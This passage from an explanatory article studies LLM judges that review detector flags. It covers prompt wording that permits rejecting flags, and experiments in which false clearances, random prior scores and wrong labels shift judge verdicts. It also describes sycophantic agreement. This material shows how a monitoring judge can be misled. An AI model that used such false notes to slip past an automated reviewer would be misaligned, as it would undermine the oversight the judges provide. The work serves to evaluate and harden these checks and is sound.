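# Giving an LLM judge permission to disagree: prompts that say a flag may be wrong, that rejection is correct, and which error to avoid

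## What does it mean to give an LLM judge permission to disagree?

An LLM judge is a large language model asked for a verdict on a piece of text, code or behaviour, such as whether a chatbot's answer broke a rule or whether a line of code contains a security hole. Often another model, a scanning tool or a person has already reported a problem with the item. The judge is given this report, called a flag, along with the item, and has to confirm or reject it. People who write prompts for such judges worry that the judge will confirm a flag merely because it exists. To give the judge permission to disagree, they add sentences, which usually say that the flag may be wrong, that rejecting a wrong flag is a correct result, and which error the judge should avoid.

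### A cheap first stage and a judge behind it

Reading everything carefully costs too much, so a developer first runs a fast, cheap detector over all the material. The developer sets it to miss as little as possible, which produces many false alarms. A slower, more capable model then reads only what the detector flagged.

Safety teams review conversations this way. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes "small, fast, and high-recall classifiers" (classifiers that miss few of the relevant cases) that select content in areas such as biology and self-harm. A reasoning model then reviews the selected content against a detailed taxonomy. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI's safety document for that model, describes a cybersecurity monitor with the same structure. A classifier escalates anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model determines which category of threat, if any, an answer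 falls into, which decides whether the user may see it. The classifier identifies only the subject, so a judge would be wrong to treat its flag as a claim that the answer is harmful.

Language models can also check warnings in code review. Static analysers, programs that search source code for patterns associated with vulnerabilities, produce warnings in bulk, and many are wrong for reasons that recur. GitHub's Security Lab used language models, mostly Claude Sonnet 3.5, to compare each warning from its analyser, CodeQL, with causes of false alarms that human reviewers had met before. For example, a repository's owner may have switched off the vulnerable job, or the job may run without any privileges worth stealing. Such safeguards take too many forms for CodeQL to detect, though a person who reads the file usually spots them quickly. The team found about 30 real vulnerabilities among the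 warnings.

Researchers also use a second LLM call to check labels. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 3,149 emails about software projects for six themes, such as whether an email assessed the work of a project's mentors. For themes with many wrong labels, a second call to the same model reread each positively labelled email, along with the first call's reason for the label, and upheld or rejected the label. Only 15% of the first-stage labels were positive, so checking only those took 85% fewer calls than rechecking the whole collection.

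A judge that reviews only a detector's flags can remove false alarms, but it never receives the items the detector missed. When the detector misses many, Dunivin and colleagues recommend sampling the items it passed and, if the sample contains too many errors, running the second check in reverse, on the passed items. To correct a miss, the judge then has to disagree with the detector's verdict that nothing is wrong, and it may go along with that verdict just as it may with a flag.

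### Two hundred flagged transcripts

Suppose a company's classifier has flagged 200 chatbot transcripts as violations of a safety policy. Of these, 60 are violations and 140 are false alarms. An LLM judge reads each transcript with its flag. If it upholds a wrong flag, it makes a false confirmation, which leaves a harmless conversation on the list and may harm the user. If it dismisses a correct flag, it makes a false rejection, and a real violation goes unnoticed unless somebody rereads the rejected items.

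A judge that confirms all 200 flags makes no false rejections and 140 false confirmations. It returns the same list it received, so staff still have to read 200 transcripts to find 60 violations, and the company has paid for 200 model calls. This may even do harm, because a list that has passed two checks looks more trustworthy than a list that has passed one, even though the share of real violations is still 30%.

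A judge that rejects every flag is just as useless as one that confirms every flag, but it scores better because it is right 140 times out of 200, or 70% of the time, against 30%. Semgrep's *Our AI Assistant is handling 60% of incoming triage work for customers*, a blog post from a company that sells code-scanning tools, points out that when most security warnings are false, a product can be "accurate" by calling every one false. The company also considers it much worse to dismiss a real vulnerability than to leave a false alarm unsorted. Which error is worse may differ in other fields, but accuracy doesn't distinguish between them, so an evaluation of a judge needs to count false confirmations and false rejections separately.

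### The prompt, one sentence at a time

A neutral prompt for the 200 transcripts could read as follows.

> An automated classifier has flagged the transcript below as a violation of the attached policy. Read the policy and the transcript. Decide whether the transcript violates the policy. Answer CONFIRM or REJECT, and give your reason in one or two sentences.

The prompt writer might first add a warning about the flag:

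> The classifier makes mistakes, and nobody has checked this flag.

The warning that a flag may be wrong lowers the weight the judge gives to the flag. The neutral prompt contains nothing about how often the classifier errs, so the judge may treat the flag as nearly settled. The warning gives no error rate, so it doesn't establish how much less weight the flag should get. It is equally true of a classifier that is wrong in one flag out of a hundred and of the one in the example, which is wrong in seven out of ten. A company that has measured the error rate could include it in the prompt.

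Next comes permission to reject:

> If the transcript does not violate the policy, REJECT is the correct answer, and it is worth as much as a correct CONFIRM.

This sentence is about the value of the two verdicts, not about the classifier. A judge might correctly read a transcript as harmless and still lean towards CONFIRM if the task seems to succeed only when it finds a violation. Without the opening condition, the sentence would present rejection as correct in every case, and a judge could follow it by rejecting flags on real violations.

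The last addition is a named failure mode, a description of the particular error that the judge should avoid:

> Do not confirm merely because the conversation mentions a dangerous subject. A question about how a poison affects the body is not in itself a request for help with poisoning someone.

With this instruction, the prompt writer is trying to steer the judge's attention. The warning and the permission would fit any flag on any subject, but to write this instruction, someone must first have looked at the false alarms and found what they have in common. If most of the 140 come from conversations that mention poisons innocently, the instruction addresses the main problem. If not, it may do nothing, or it may lead the judge to excuse a transcript in which the user asks about a poison and then asks for help using it.

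All of these additions leave the verdict open. Some developers go further and tell the judge to presume that a flag is wrong, which is closer to an order to disagree unless convinced. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, writes in the documentation for its product Neo that the verifier's "default position is that every finding is a false positive", and that it needs evidence of its own before it accepts one.

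### Wording in published prompts

All three instructions appear in a prompt that GitHub's Security Lab uses to look for vulnerabilities in open-source projects. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* explains that a model first suggests the types of vulnerability a piece of software is likely to have, and a separate task with a fresh context then audits each suggestion. The audit prompt says that the suggestions "have not been properly verified" and were made only because such problems are common in that type of application. This warning is better than most because it includes the reason for doubt. The prompt later says that "it is ok to conclude that there is no security issue". It also names errors to avoid, including attack scenarios that depend on stolen credentials and reports of behaviour that the software's developers intended.

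The first step, run on 40 repositories with GPT-5 family models, produced 1,003 suggestions, of which the audit upheld 139 and rejected 864. After removing duplicates, the team inspected 91 of the upheld suggestions by hand. It could not reproduce 20, judged 52 too minor to matter, and kept 19 as serious enough to report. It is unclear how much the wording contributed to the rejections, because GitHub reports no run without these sentences, and the same prompt demands file names, line numbers and a realistic attack for every confirmed issue. The team had worried that the audit would become too conservative, but was reassured by the real vulnerabilities it found. Those finds show that the audit upholds some real problems, but GitHub does not report how many it wrongly rejected.

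Prompts that name failure modes can list the first stage's mistakes or the reviewer's own. The critic prompt of Dunivin and colleagues lists two mistakes of the first stage, which are taking a debate about a criterion for an assessment of the project and stretching the definition of the theme. For the mentoring theme, it tells the critic to be "particularly suspicious when an author asserts their mentor status" without connecting it to the state of the project. *False Positive Check*, a set of instructions that the security firm Trail of Bits publishes for the coding agent Claude Code, also lists the reviewer's own bad habits, under the heading "Rationalizations to Reject". One is planning to analyze the remaining bugs rapidly, and the prescribed response is to go back and verify the next bug in full.

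Anthropic describes similar filters in its own products. According to *Automate security reviews with Claude Code*, its review tool for code changes applies "customizable rules to filter out false-positives and known issues". In *Claude Security*, the model re-examines each finding "to prove or disprove it". These product descriptions don't measure what the filters gain or lose.

### The right weight for a flag

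A good judge still gives the flag some weight. Suppose the classifier in the example picked its 200 transcripts from 10,000 that included 80 violations. A random transcript then has a 0.8% chance of being a violation, while a flagged one has a 30% chance. Most of the classifier's flags are wrong, but a flagged transcript is still nearly forty times as likely to be a violation as a random one. A judge that ignored the flag would treat a borderline transcript as ordinary traffic and reject the flag too easily.

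But all 200 transcripts are flagged, so the flag cannot help the judge tell them apart. It sets the judge's starting point at 30%, and any movement from there has to be based on the transcript, or on a confidence score or stated reason if the classifier gives one that varies from case to case. Deference means moving closer to the classifier's verdict than this evidence warrants.

How much a judge should trust a flag therefore depends on the source, and even one source's accuracy may vary. Dunivin and colleagues audited 60 positive labels for each theme and found that 8% of the labels for corporate involvement were wrong, compared with 53% of those for mentoring, even though the same model had read the same emails. A warning of fixed strength is unlikely to suit both themes, and the researchers sent only the four themes with the most errors to the second stage.

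Experimenters who want to measure deference avoid this difficulty by using an earlier verdict that carries no information, so judges have no good reason to follow it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told judges that an answer had previously received a low score, which they had actually drawn at random. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores. With a real classifier, some deference would be proper, and Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores sometimes help human raters calibrate.

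### Better judgement or more rejections

An instruction that makes the judge reject more flags will nearly always reduce false confirmations. It may do so by improving discrimination, which is how well the judge tells correct flags from incorrect ones. Or it may raise the decision threshold, the amount of evidence the judge requires to confirm a flag, so that the judge rejects more correct flags as well as more incorrect ones. The table gives invented results for the 200 transcripts.

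| Judge | Violations confirmed (of 60) | False rejections | False confirmations (of 140) | Right verdicts (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 60 | 0 | 140 | 60 |
| Neutral prompt | 54 | 6 | 98 | 96 |
| With instructions, better discrimination | 54 | 6 | 56 | 138 |
| With instructions, higher threshold | 42 | 18 | 56 | 126 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 60 | 0 | 140 |

Each set of instructions removes 42 false confirmations. One keeps every real violation that the neutral prompt had caught, while the other loses 12 of them. The second result is an over-correction, in which the judge rejects more wrong flags but also rejects more right ones. It is easy to overlook because the number of right verdicts still rises from 96 to 126, and the share of real violations on the confirmed list rises from 36% to 43%. A developer who tested the new prompt only on false alarms could not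 tell the two cases apart.

Dunivin and colleagues ran into this problem while drafting their critic prompt. An email could give several reasons for a label, and the critic tended to report an error if one of them failed, even when another was sound. To counter this, they added a sentence and marked it as critically important: "One error shall never negate a strong valid statement of project status". The critic still sometimes vetoed correct labels.

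## Why do judges go along with earlier verdicts, and when do they resist?

A judge may uphold a wrong flag because it gives the flag too much weight, or because it accepts nearly everything it reads, in which case the flag made no difference. To tell these apart, researchers show a judge the same item several times and change only the earlier verdict.

### Four possible causes

Anchoring is the tendency to shift a judgment toward whatever value is in view. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, recall a classic experiment in which people estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw the random number 65 guessed 45%, while those who saw 10 guessed 25%. An earlier verdict may influence a language model in the same way, as previous scores did in tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues. If anchoring were the only reason judges go along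 with earlier verdicts, a verdict that cleared an item would influence them about as much as one that flagged it.

A model may also have learned to agree. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, which reward agreement if people prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Shahriar and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it requires a user who states a belief, and a scanner's report involves no such user. Still, a model might extend the tendency to any opinion in its prompt.

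*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges choosing the better of two answers respond to a majority opinion, which is similar to an earlier verdict. When told that most people preferred the worse answer, o4-mini reversed 8.8% of its correct verdicts and GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed 43.6%. Some of these reversals are probably ordinary inconsistency, since across all the study's tests the judges also turned some wrong verdicts into right ones. In a separate test, the worse answer agreed with the user or flattered them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 8.1% of its correct verdicts in this test and 19.5% in the majority test, while o4-mini reversed 14.8% and 8.8%. A judge can therefore be more susceptible to one influence than the other, though some of the weaker judges were susceptible to both.

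*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) proposes that a judge may treat an earlier verdict as work already done. If a report clears a piece of code by stating that it contains the necessary check, the judge can skip looking for that check and focus on something else. A flag doesn't reduce the work in this way, because the judge still has to look for the problem it points to. This would make judges more likely to follow clearances than flags.

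Finally, a judge may lean towards one answer even when it sees no earlier verdict. In the results, this lean can be mistaken for deference or resistance. For example, a judge that calls every function vulnerable will uphold every wrong flag and reject every false clearance.

### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao tested their idea on C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset that pairs functions containing a known vulnerability with the same functions after developers fixed them. Their main set had 187 pairs. The judge read one function at a time and answered VULNERABLE or SAFE, so an ideal judge would flag the vulnerable version in each pair and clear the fixed one.

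Along with the code, the judge usually saw notes from a static analyser that the researchers had built. For each risky operation, such as reading an array at a given position, the notes listed the checks that protect it, which indicate that it is safe, and any missing checks, which indicate that it is not. The notes are narrower than a flag on a whole transcript because they leave the verdict on the function to the judge.

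The researchers compared six conditions:

- no notes;
- all the true notes;
- true notes about the operations that the fix had touched;
- true notes about other operations;
- false clearances of vulnerable functions;
- false alarms about patched functions.

A false clearance replaced a true complaint with an invented guarantee that cited a line of code. One claimed that line 12 checked whether an index was negative, when line 12 only returned an error value. A false alarm either restored a complaint that the fix had resolved or claimed that an existing check gave no protection. The judge could refute both kinds of note by reading the function, but the prompt described the analysis as "exact for this function's code", which gave the judge some reason to trust it.

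Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only two points in the two configurations that Liu and Gao tested this way, which could be chance. False notes had a larger effect. The table compares false and true notes about the same operations for the first four model configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions caught, true notes | Caught, false clearances | Patched functions cleared, true notes | Cleared, false alarms |
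|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With false clearances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had caught with true notes, and caught one that it had missed with them. With false alarms, it correctly cleared eight more patched functions than with true notes, and wrongly flagged none that it had cleared with them. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was measured on only 29 functions and may be due to chance. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations that Liu and Gao eventually tested.

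The 11-point drop is measured against true notes, which correctly flag the function as vulnerable. Those notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection by about six points over no notes, though this gain was not significant either. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing a useful hint, and the rest from the false clearance.

The judges' written answers fit the idea that they treat a clearance as work already done. After a false alarm, a judge typically looked at the operation, quoted the check and concluded that the note was a false positive. After a false clearance, it more often repeated the note as fact and moved on. By an automatic count of phrases that dispute a note, deepseek-chat objected to false alarms in 80% of its answers and to false clearances in 28%. The exception was qwen-plus, which objected more often to false clearances (45%) than to false alarms (36%).

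A simple tendency to agree doesn't explain this pattern well, because both kinds of note came from the same analyser and were presented as equally exact. But Liu and Gao do not rule it out. A model trained to please may agree most readily with statements that shorten its task, and a prompt that tells the model to act as a security auditor may make it notice alarms more than reassurances.

### Separating the pull from the lean

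Accuracy can hide deference in a model that flags almost everything. With true notes, qwen-plus called 77% of the functions vulnerable, so a false alarm had little room to push it further. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards their own claims, relative to true notes about the same operations:

> clearance shift = P(SAFE | false clearance) − P(SAFE | true notes)
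>
> alarm shift = P(VULNERABLE | false alarm) − P(VULNERABLE | true notes)
>
> asymmetry = clearance shift − alarm shift

P(SAFE | false clearance) is the share of functions that the judge called safe after reading a false clearance. The clearance shift covers vulnerable functions, and the alarm shift covers patched ones. A shift of +1 means that false notes changed every verdict to match what they claimed, and a negative shift means that they moved verdicts in the opposite direction. The asymmetry is the clearance shift minus the alarm shift, so it would be zero if a judge followed both kinds of note equally. In the first four configurations, the average clearance shift was +0.03 and the average alarm shift was −0.10, so the asymmetry was 0.03 − (−0.10) = +0.13.

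Liu and Gao had devised the measure after seeing these four results, so they fixed their prediction and analysis before testing seven new models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. They published the record of the prediction only afterwards, so outsiders can't confirm its date. The average asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24), and it was positive in six of the seven models. False clearances lowered detection, relative to true notes, by 19 points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max.

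Neither sort of false note affected the seventh model, Kimi K2.6, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the model called 79% of the functions vulnerable and cleared only 22% of the patched ones even with true notes. A judge that seems resistant on one set of functions may also not be on another. False clearances hardly affected qwen-plus in the main set, but they cut its detection rate from 89% to 78% on a fresh sample.

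All of these results come from short functions that the judges read in isolation, and nine of the eleven configurations ran with the model's reasoning mode off. Clearances may influence a judge less, or more, when it can search a whole codebase.

### Not looking or not being able to tell

The asymmetry might also arise because false clearances are harder to refute. A judge only has to find an existing check to refute a false alarm, but it has to establish that a check is absent to refute a false clearance. The judges may have tried to do this and failed.

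To examine this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to compare each note with the code instead of giving a verdict on the function. The model had to quote the deciding line and mark the note as confirmed, refuted or unclear.

| Claim in the note | Number of claims | Refuted | Confirmed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False clearance | 251 | 76% | 10% | 14% |
| True clearance | 203 | 2% | 90% | 8% |
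| False alarm | 428 | 79% | 6% | 15% |
| True alarm | 488 | 45% | 31% | 24% |

When asked to check, the model refuted false clearances almost as often as false alarms. It could detect most false clearances, so it missed them in the ordinary task mainly because it didn't check. An earlier test of the same model also suggests this. When it reasoned about small Python programs, the researchers could verify 337 of its claims about their structure, and all were correct.

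Some of the difference remained even when the model looked. Among 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false alarm about the patched function in 48 pairs, but every false clearance of the vulnerable function in only 36. Liu and Gao ran this check on only one model.

The model refuted 45% of true alarms, which is a problem for anyone who wants a judge to reject flags more freely. If half of a detector's flags were right, and a judge rejected 45% of those and 79% of the wrong ones, as this model did, more than a third of its rejections would be mistakes. The model could distinguish true alarms from false ones to some extent, but it was much better at distinguishing correct clearances from wrong ones. Its resistance to false alarms in the main experiment therefore came partly from a suspicion of all alarms.

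### When the earlier verdict gives no reason

Shahriar and colleagues also used PrimeVul, but the earlier verdicts in their prompts included no reasoning for the judge to check. They told the judge only that an automated security analysis had marked the code SAFE or VULNERABLE or, in a milder version, that the code had passed or failed the security checks. They applied each label to both vulnerable and safe functions, so the labels didn't indicate which functions were vulnerable.

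Six of the eight models followed the label. With the blunter wording, changing the label from SAFE to VULNERABLE raised the share of vulnerable functions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught by 28 percentage points, and the share of safe functions it wrongly flagged by 32 points. The increases were 41 and 45 points for LLaMA 3.3, and about 9 points for both measures for LLaMA 4.

GPT 5.2 went against the label when the prompt described code as VULNERABLE, and its detection rate for real vulnerabilities was nine points lower than with a neutral prompt. Describing code as SAFE made almost no difference. Mistral Small 3's response depended on the wording. It went against the labels "marked SAFE" and "marked VULNERABLE", but agreed with the prompt when told that the code had passed or failed its checks.

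In nearly every case, the share of vulnerable functions caught and the share of safe functions wrongly flagged rose or fell together. Across all the cues in the study, which also included the author's reputation and how the prompt framed the task, each one-point increase in the first share came with an increase of about one point in the second (a regression slope of 0.994). The cues therefore moved the decision threshold but barely changed discrimination between vulnerable and safe functions.

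This kind of shift may be rational, because the models had no way to know that the label was useless, and a real scanner's verdict would justify some change in judgment. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a judge using the label sensibly would inspect the code more closely, and closer inspection would not find vulnerabilities in safe functions. They also found that models that switched to VULNERABLE often described a defect that did not exist. The output format's ten-word limit on explanations may have encouraged this.

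These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and Gao, who found that false alarms did no harm. The most likely explanation is that their alarms were specific. A note that a check is missing before a particular operation gives the judge a claim it can verify in the code, while the bare word VULNERABLE leaves it to decide how much to trust the source. No experiment has compared both forms of flag on the same models, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, a developer could reduce deference by having the detector state what is wrong and where.

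Labels also moved verdicts more for vulnerabilities that require following the program's logic (17 points on average) than for those with a recognisable surface pattern (10 points). An earlier verdict seems to have the most influence when the judge would otherwise be unsure.

Even one sentence about the benefit of a verdict can make models more likely to give it. When Shahriar and colleagues told models that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays, the models' vulnerability detection rate was 25 percentage points lower on average than with a neutral prompt. A warning about the damage from missed vulnerabilities barely changed detection, perhaps because the models already associate the task with that danger.

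### Judges that accept almost everything

Outside security, judges can lean strongly towards accepting earlier verdicts. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. The feedback resembles a flag because it points to a mistake, but here every program was faulty, and the judge had to decide whether the feedback had identified the fault correctly. Human experts labelled the output of six of the models.

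Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. About a fifth of the invalid feedback referred to code that did not exist in the student's program, which a careful reader should notice. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

The judges' overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepts everything. The same rates would be much more damaging with the 200 flagged transcripts from the earlier example, where the judge would confirm about 58 of the 60 violations but also 105 of the 140 false alarms.

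Adding more judges would not have solved the problem, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 models. A majority vote caught 19% of the invalid feedback, and a rule that let any four judges reject an item caught 31%.

It is unclear how much of this is deference, because Jain and colleagues did not ask the judges to diagnose the programs without seeing the feedback. The judges may have trusted the feedback, leaned towards "valid" in general, or failed to understand the students' mistakes. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier.

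### Outcomes and facts of earlier cases

Some systems show a judge earlier verdicts on similar items, as precedents. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, studied models that approve or deny requests, such as refund claims, under a written policy. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Each prompt included three past cases, which were copies of the request with a few details changed.

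In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game whose cooperative mode had disappeared after an update. With three past cases recorded as DENY, the model approved the refund in none of six attempts. When the researchers changed only the recorded decisions to APPROVE, it approved the refund in all six.

Yao and colleagues also varied whether the facts of the past cases justified approval or denial under the policy. The table gives the share of the 65 requests that DeepSeek approved.

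| Decision recorded on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

On average, changing the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 41.7 points. But without recorded decisions, strong past cases lowered approval by 26.2 points compared with weak ones. A borderline request may look worse beside three requests that clearly satisfy the rules. Both effects were somewhat smaller in GPT-5.6 Luna.

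At least part of the drop moved the model away from the human answer. Yao and colleagues had people judge some of the requests to check whether the drop was a sensible correction, made because the strong cases revealed what the request lacked. The strong cases lowered approval by about 25 points on requests that people would approve and 23 points on those they would deny.

A single tendency to agree with the context cannot produce both effects. The recorded outcome of an earlier case acts as an anchor, while the facts of that case act as a standard of comparison. If a safety judge reacts the same way, past transcripts with clear violations could make a milder violation look harmless, even as the flags recorded on those transcripts push the judge towards confirming the new flag.

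Recorded decisions had more influence when the past cases closely resembled the request. Changing those decisions moved approval by 43 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the facts still moved approval by 22 points.

### Which judges need permission to reject

Telling a judge that it may reject flags makes sense if it confirms wrong ones just because the code was flagged, as LLaMA 3.3 did with code marked VULNERABLE. GPT 5.2 was already dismissing real vulnerabilities, and encouraging it to reject flags could make it miss more of them. A developer who copies a prompt that worked for one model to another may therefore make the second model's judgments worse.

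How much a judge needs permission to disagree also depends on what the flag contains and how hard the item is. When a flag names a specific missing check, many models look for it without encouragement. They are more likely to need encouragement when a flag gives no reasons and the evidence is close to balanced. In either case, the developer has to know how the judge behaves without a flag, because a judge that already leans heavily towards one answer may have a problem unrelated to deference.

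A judge that reviews clearances needs permission to find a problem that the earlier check missed. Liu and Gao's results suggest that it needs this more than most judges need permission to reject a flag. The usual wording has the opposite effect. For example, GitHub's assurance that it is fine to find no security issue would make the judge more likely to accept an earlier verdict that the code is safe.

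Telling a judge that feedback may be wrong may not be enough, even when the judge clearly accepts too much. Jain and colleagues introduced the feedback in their prompt with the words "may be invalid", but most of the judges still accepted more than three-quarters of the invalid feedback. Without those words, the judges might have accepted even more, but the researchers did not test this. The worked example in the prompt, which opened with a piece of valid feedback, may also have encouraged the judges to accept.

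## Does telling the judge that the flag may be wrong reduce deference?

Warnings about an earlier verdict have worked well in some experiments and failed in others, perhaps because the warnings differed in content. Jain and colleagues used the phrase "may be invalid", which only raises a possibility. Other researchers ordered the judge to ignore the earlier verdict, or told it what was wrong with the source. The verdicts also varied, and included failing scores, wrong labels and a record that wrongly cleared documents. No published experiment appears to have attached a warning to a false flag and counted how often a judge then rejected the flag, so the answer for flags has to be inferred from these related cases.

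### Four kinds of warning

The bluntest warning tells the judge to disregard the earlier verdict entirely, even if the source is usually right. Saying that the verdict may be wrong lets the judge give it some weight but doesn't specify how much. Saying that the verdict is unverified gives the judge a reason for doubt that applies equally to everything the source reports.

The most specific kind of warning describes a defect in the source, which often makes only one kind of result less reliable. If a list of recalled cars is incomplete, a car's absence from it is weak evidence that the car wasn't recalled, but the cars it does list are no less likely to have been recalled. A detector that raises too many alarms has the opposite defect, so its flags are weak evidence even though its clearances are fairly reliable.

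Kapetanovic and colleagues tested an order to disregard. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested the last two kinds on the same items.

| Kind of warning | Wording in the prompt | Used by | Earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard it | "Disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata" | Kapetanovic and colleagues | A failing score or a wrong label |
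| It may be wrong | "may be invalid" | Jain and colleagues | Feedback on a faulty program |
| It is unverified | "unverified note from an automated tagger" | Shah and colleagues | A line from a record of replaced documents |
| Its source has gaps | "it omits some replacements" | Shah and colleagues | The same line |

Instructing the judge to check the earlier verdict against the evidence goes further than a warning because it gives the judge a specific task. Liu and Gao tried an instruction that presented the analyser's assurances as claims to verify, but its benefit did not replicate on new code.

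### Failing scores from an earlier round

Kapetanovic and colleagues studied a common setup where a model keeps revising a text until a judge gives it a passing score. The judge may see the score from the previous round. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, five each on summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 produced one answer of moderate to good quality for each task. The judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.

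Every answer appeared under three conditions:

- no metadata;
- a note that the answer was a revision;
- a note that the answer was a revision, with the number of the attempt and a previous score.

The prompt presented the previous score as genuine, but it was drawn at random. It was always below the pass mark, which makes it similar to a flag.

Eight judges scored each answer 100 times in each condition, at each of four settings for the randomness of the output. The table compares the third condition with the first.

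| Judge | Change in mean score | Change in share of answers that passed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The change in mean score for the last judge could be chance, and so could the changes in passes for the last two judges. Larger judges were not more resistant, since the two API models at the top of the table shifted most. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by only 0.05 for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for the other three task types, so a test on code reviews alone may understate deference on other tasks.

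The note about revision usually had a smaller effect than the full metadata. But the third condition added an attempt number as well as a score, so the experiment does not show how much of the shift came from the score alone.

The size of the previous score sometimes made no difference. In a creative-writing task that the researchers chose because its effect was strong, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a previous score. Without metadata, the model assigned a probability of 93% to 5 as the first digit of its score. With a previous score, it assigned almost all the probability to 4, whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the scores of the two larger Llama models hardly changed.

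### Wrong labels on 441 messages

The researchers also used 441 messages from a real system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or "shaft", the system's name for prohibited content. An older classifier, Llama-3-8B, had labelled about half of the messages correctly. GPT-4.1 then judged all 441 messages again and was sometimes shown an earlier label.

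When GPT-4.1 saw no label, it corrected 21.62% of the 222 messages that the classifier had mislabeled. Telling it that this was a re-evaluation made little difference (22.97%), but showing it the classifier's wrong label cut corrections to 11.26%.

The researchers made up a wrong label for each of the other 219 messages, which the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label. When it was given the wrong label, it switched to that label on 17 of the 167.

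The warning told the judge to use only the scoring criteria and said that metadata "MUST NOT influence your judgment". With this warning in the prompt, GPT-4.1 judged 163 messages correctly when it saw no label, but it switched to the wrong label on 7 of them when shown one. The table's counts for both groups are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Neutral prompt, no label | Neutral prompt, wrong label | Warning, no label | Warning, wrong label |
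|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors corrected (of 222) | 48 | 25 | 66 | 50 |
| Other messages judged correctly (of 219) | 167 | 150 | 163 | 163 |

In the second group, the warning reduced deference. Wrong labels reduced the judge's correct verdicts by 17 with the neutral prompt and caused no net reduction with the warning. The difference between the two prompts was 7.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 13.7). When there was no label, the judge gave four fewer correct verdicts with the warning than with the neutral prompt, which could be due to chance.

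The first group is harder to interpret. The warning doubled corrections from 25 to 50 when the judge saw the wrong label, but it also raised them from 48 to 66 when the judge saw no label, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with the label. The label reduced corrections by 23 with the neutral prompt and still reduced them by 16 with the warning. The warning looks more effective on another measure. With the neutral prompt, the label increased the share of messages on which GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's error by 15.8 points, compared with 7.7 points with the warning.

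Many of these errors would occur whatever warning the prompt gave, because GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer on 65.77% of the first group without seeing the classifier's label. A developer who looked only at the system's final output might attribute this agreement to deference, even though the two models had made the same mistake separately.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also asked the judge to reason step by step before answering. In the first group, this raised corrections to 82 without the label and 50 with it. In the second, it lowered correct verdicts to 149 without the label and 137 with it, and GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label in 20 of the 149 cases. Step-by-step reasoning changed many verdicts but did not reliably make the judge more independent.

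### When the number stops mattering but the shift remains

The same warning did not reduce deference when Kapetanovic and colleagues tested it on scores. They used GPT-4.1 and a single summarising task, making 100 calls without metadata and 100 with each of four previous scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

| Prompt | Mean score without metadata | Mean score with metadata | Shift | Change per point of previous score |
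|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 |

The shift is the average effect of showing a previous score. The last column is a slope, which measures how much the size of that score mattered. Since the four previous scores average 2.475, a straight line through the results has this form:

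> score = score without metadata + shift + slope × (previous score − 2.475)

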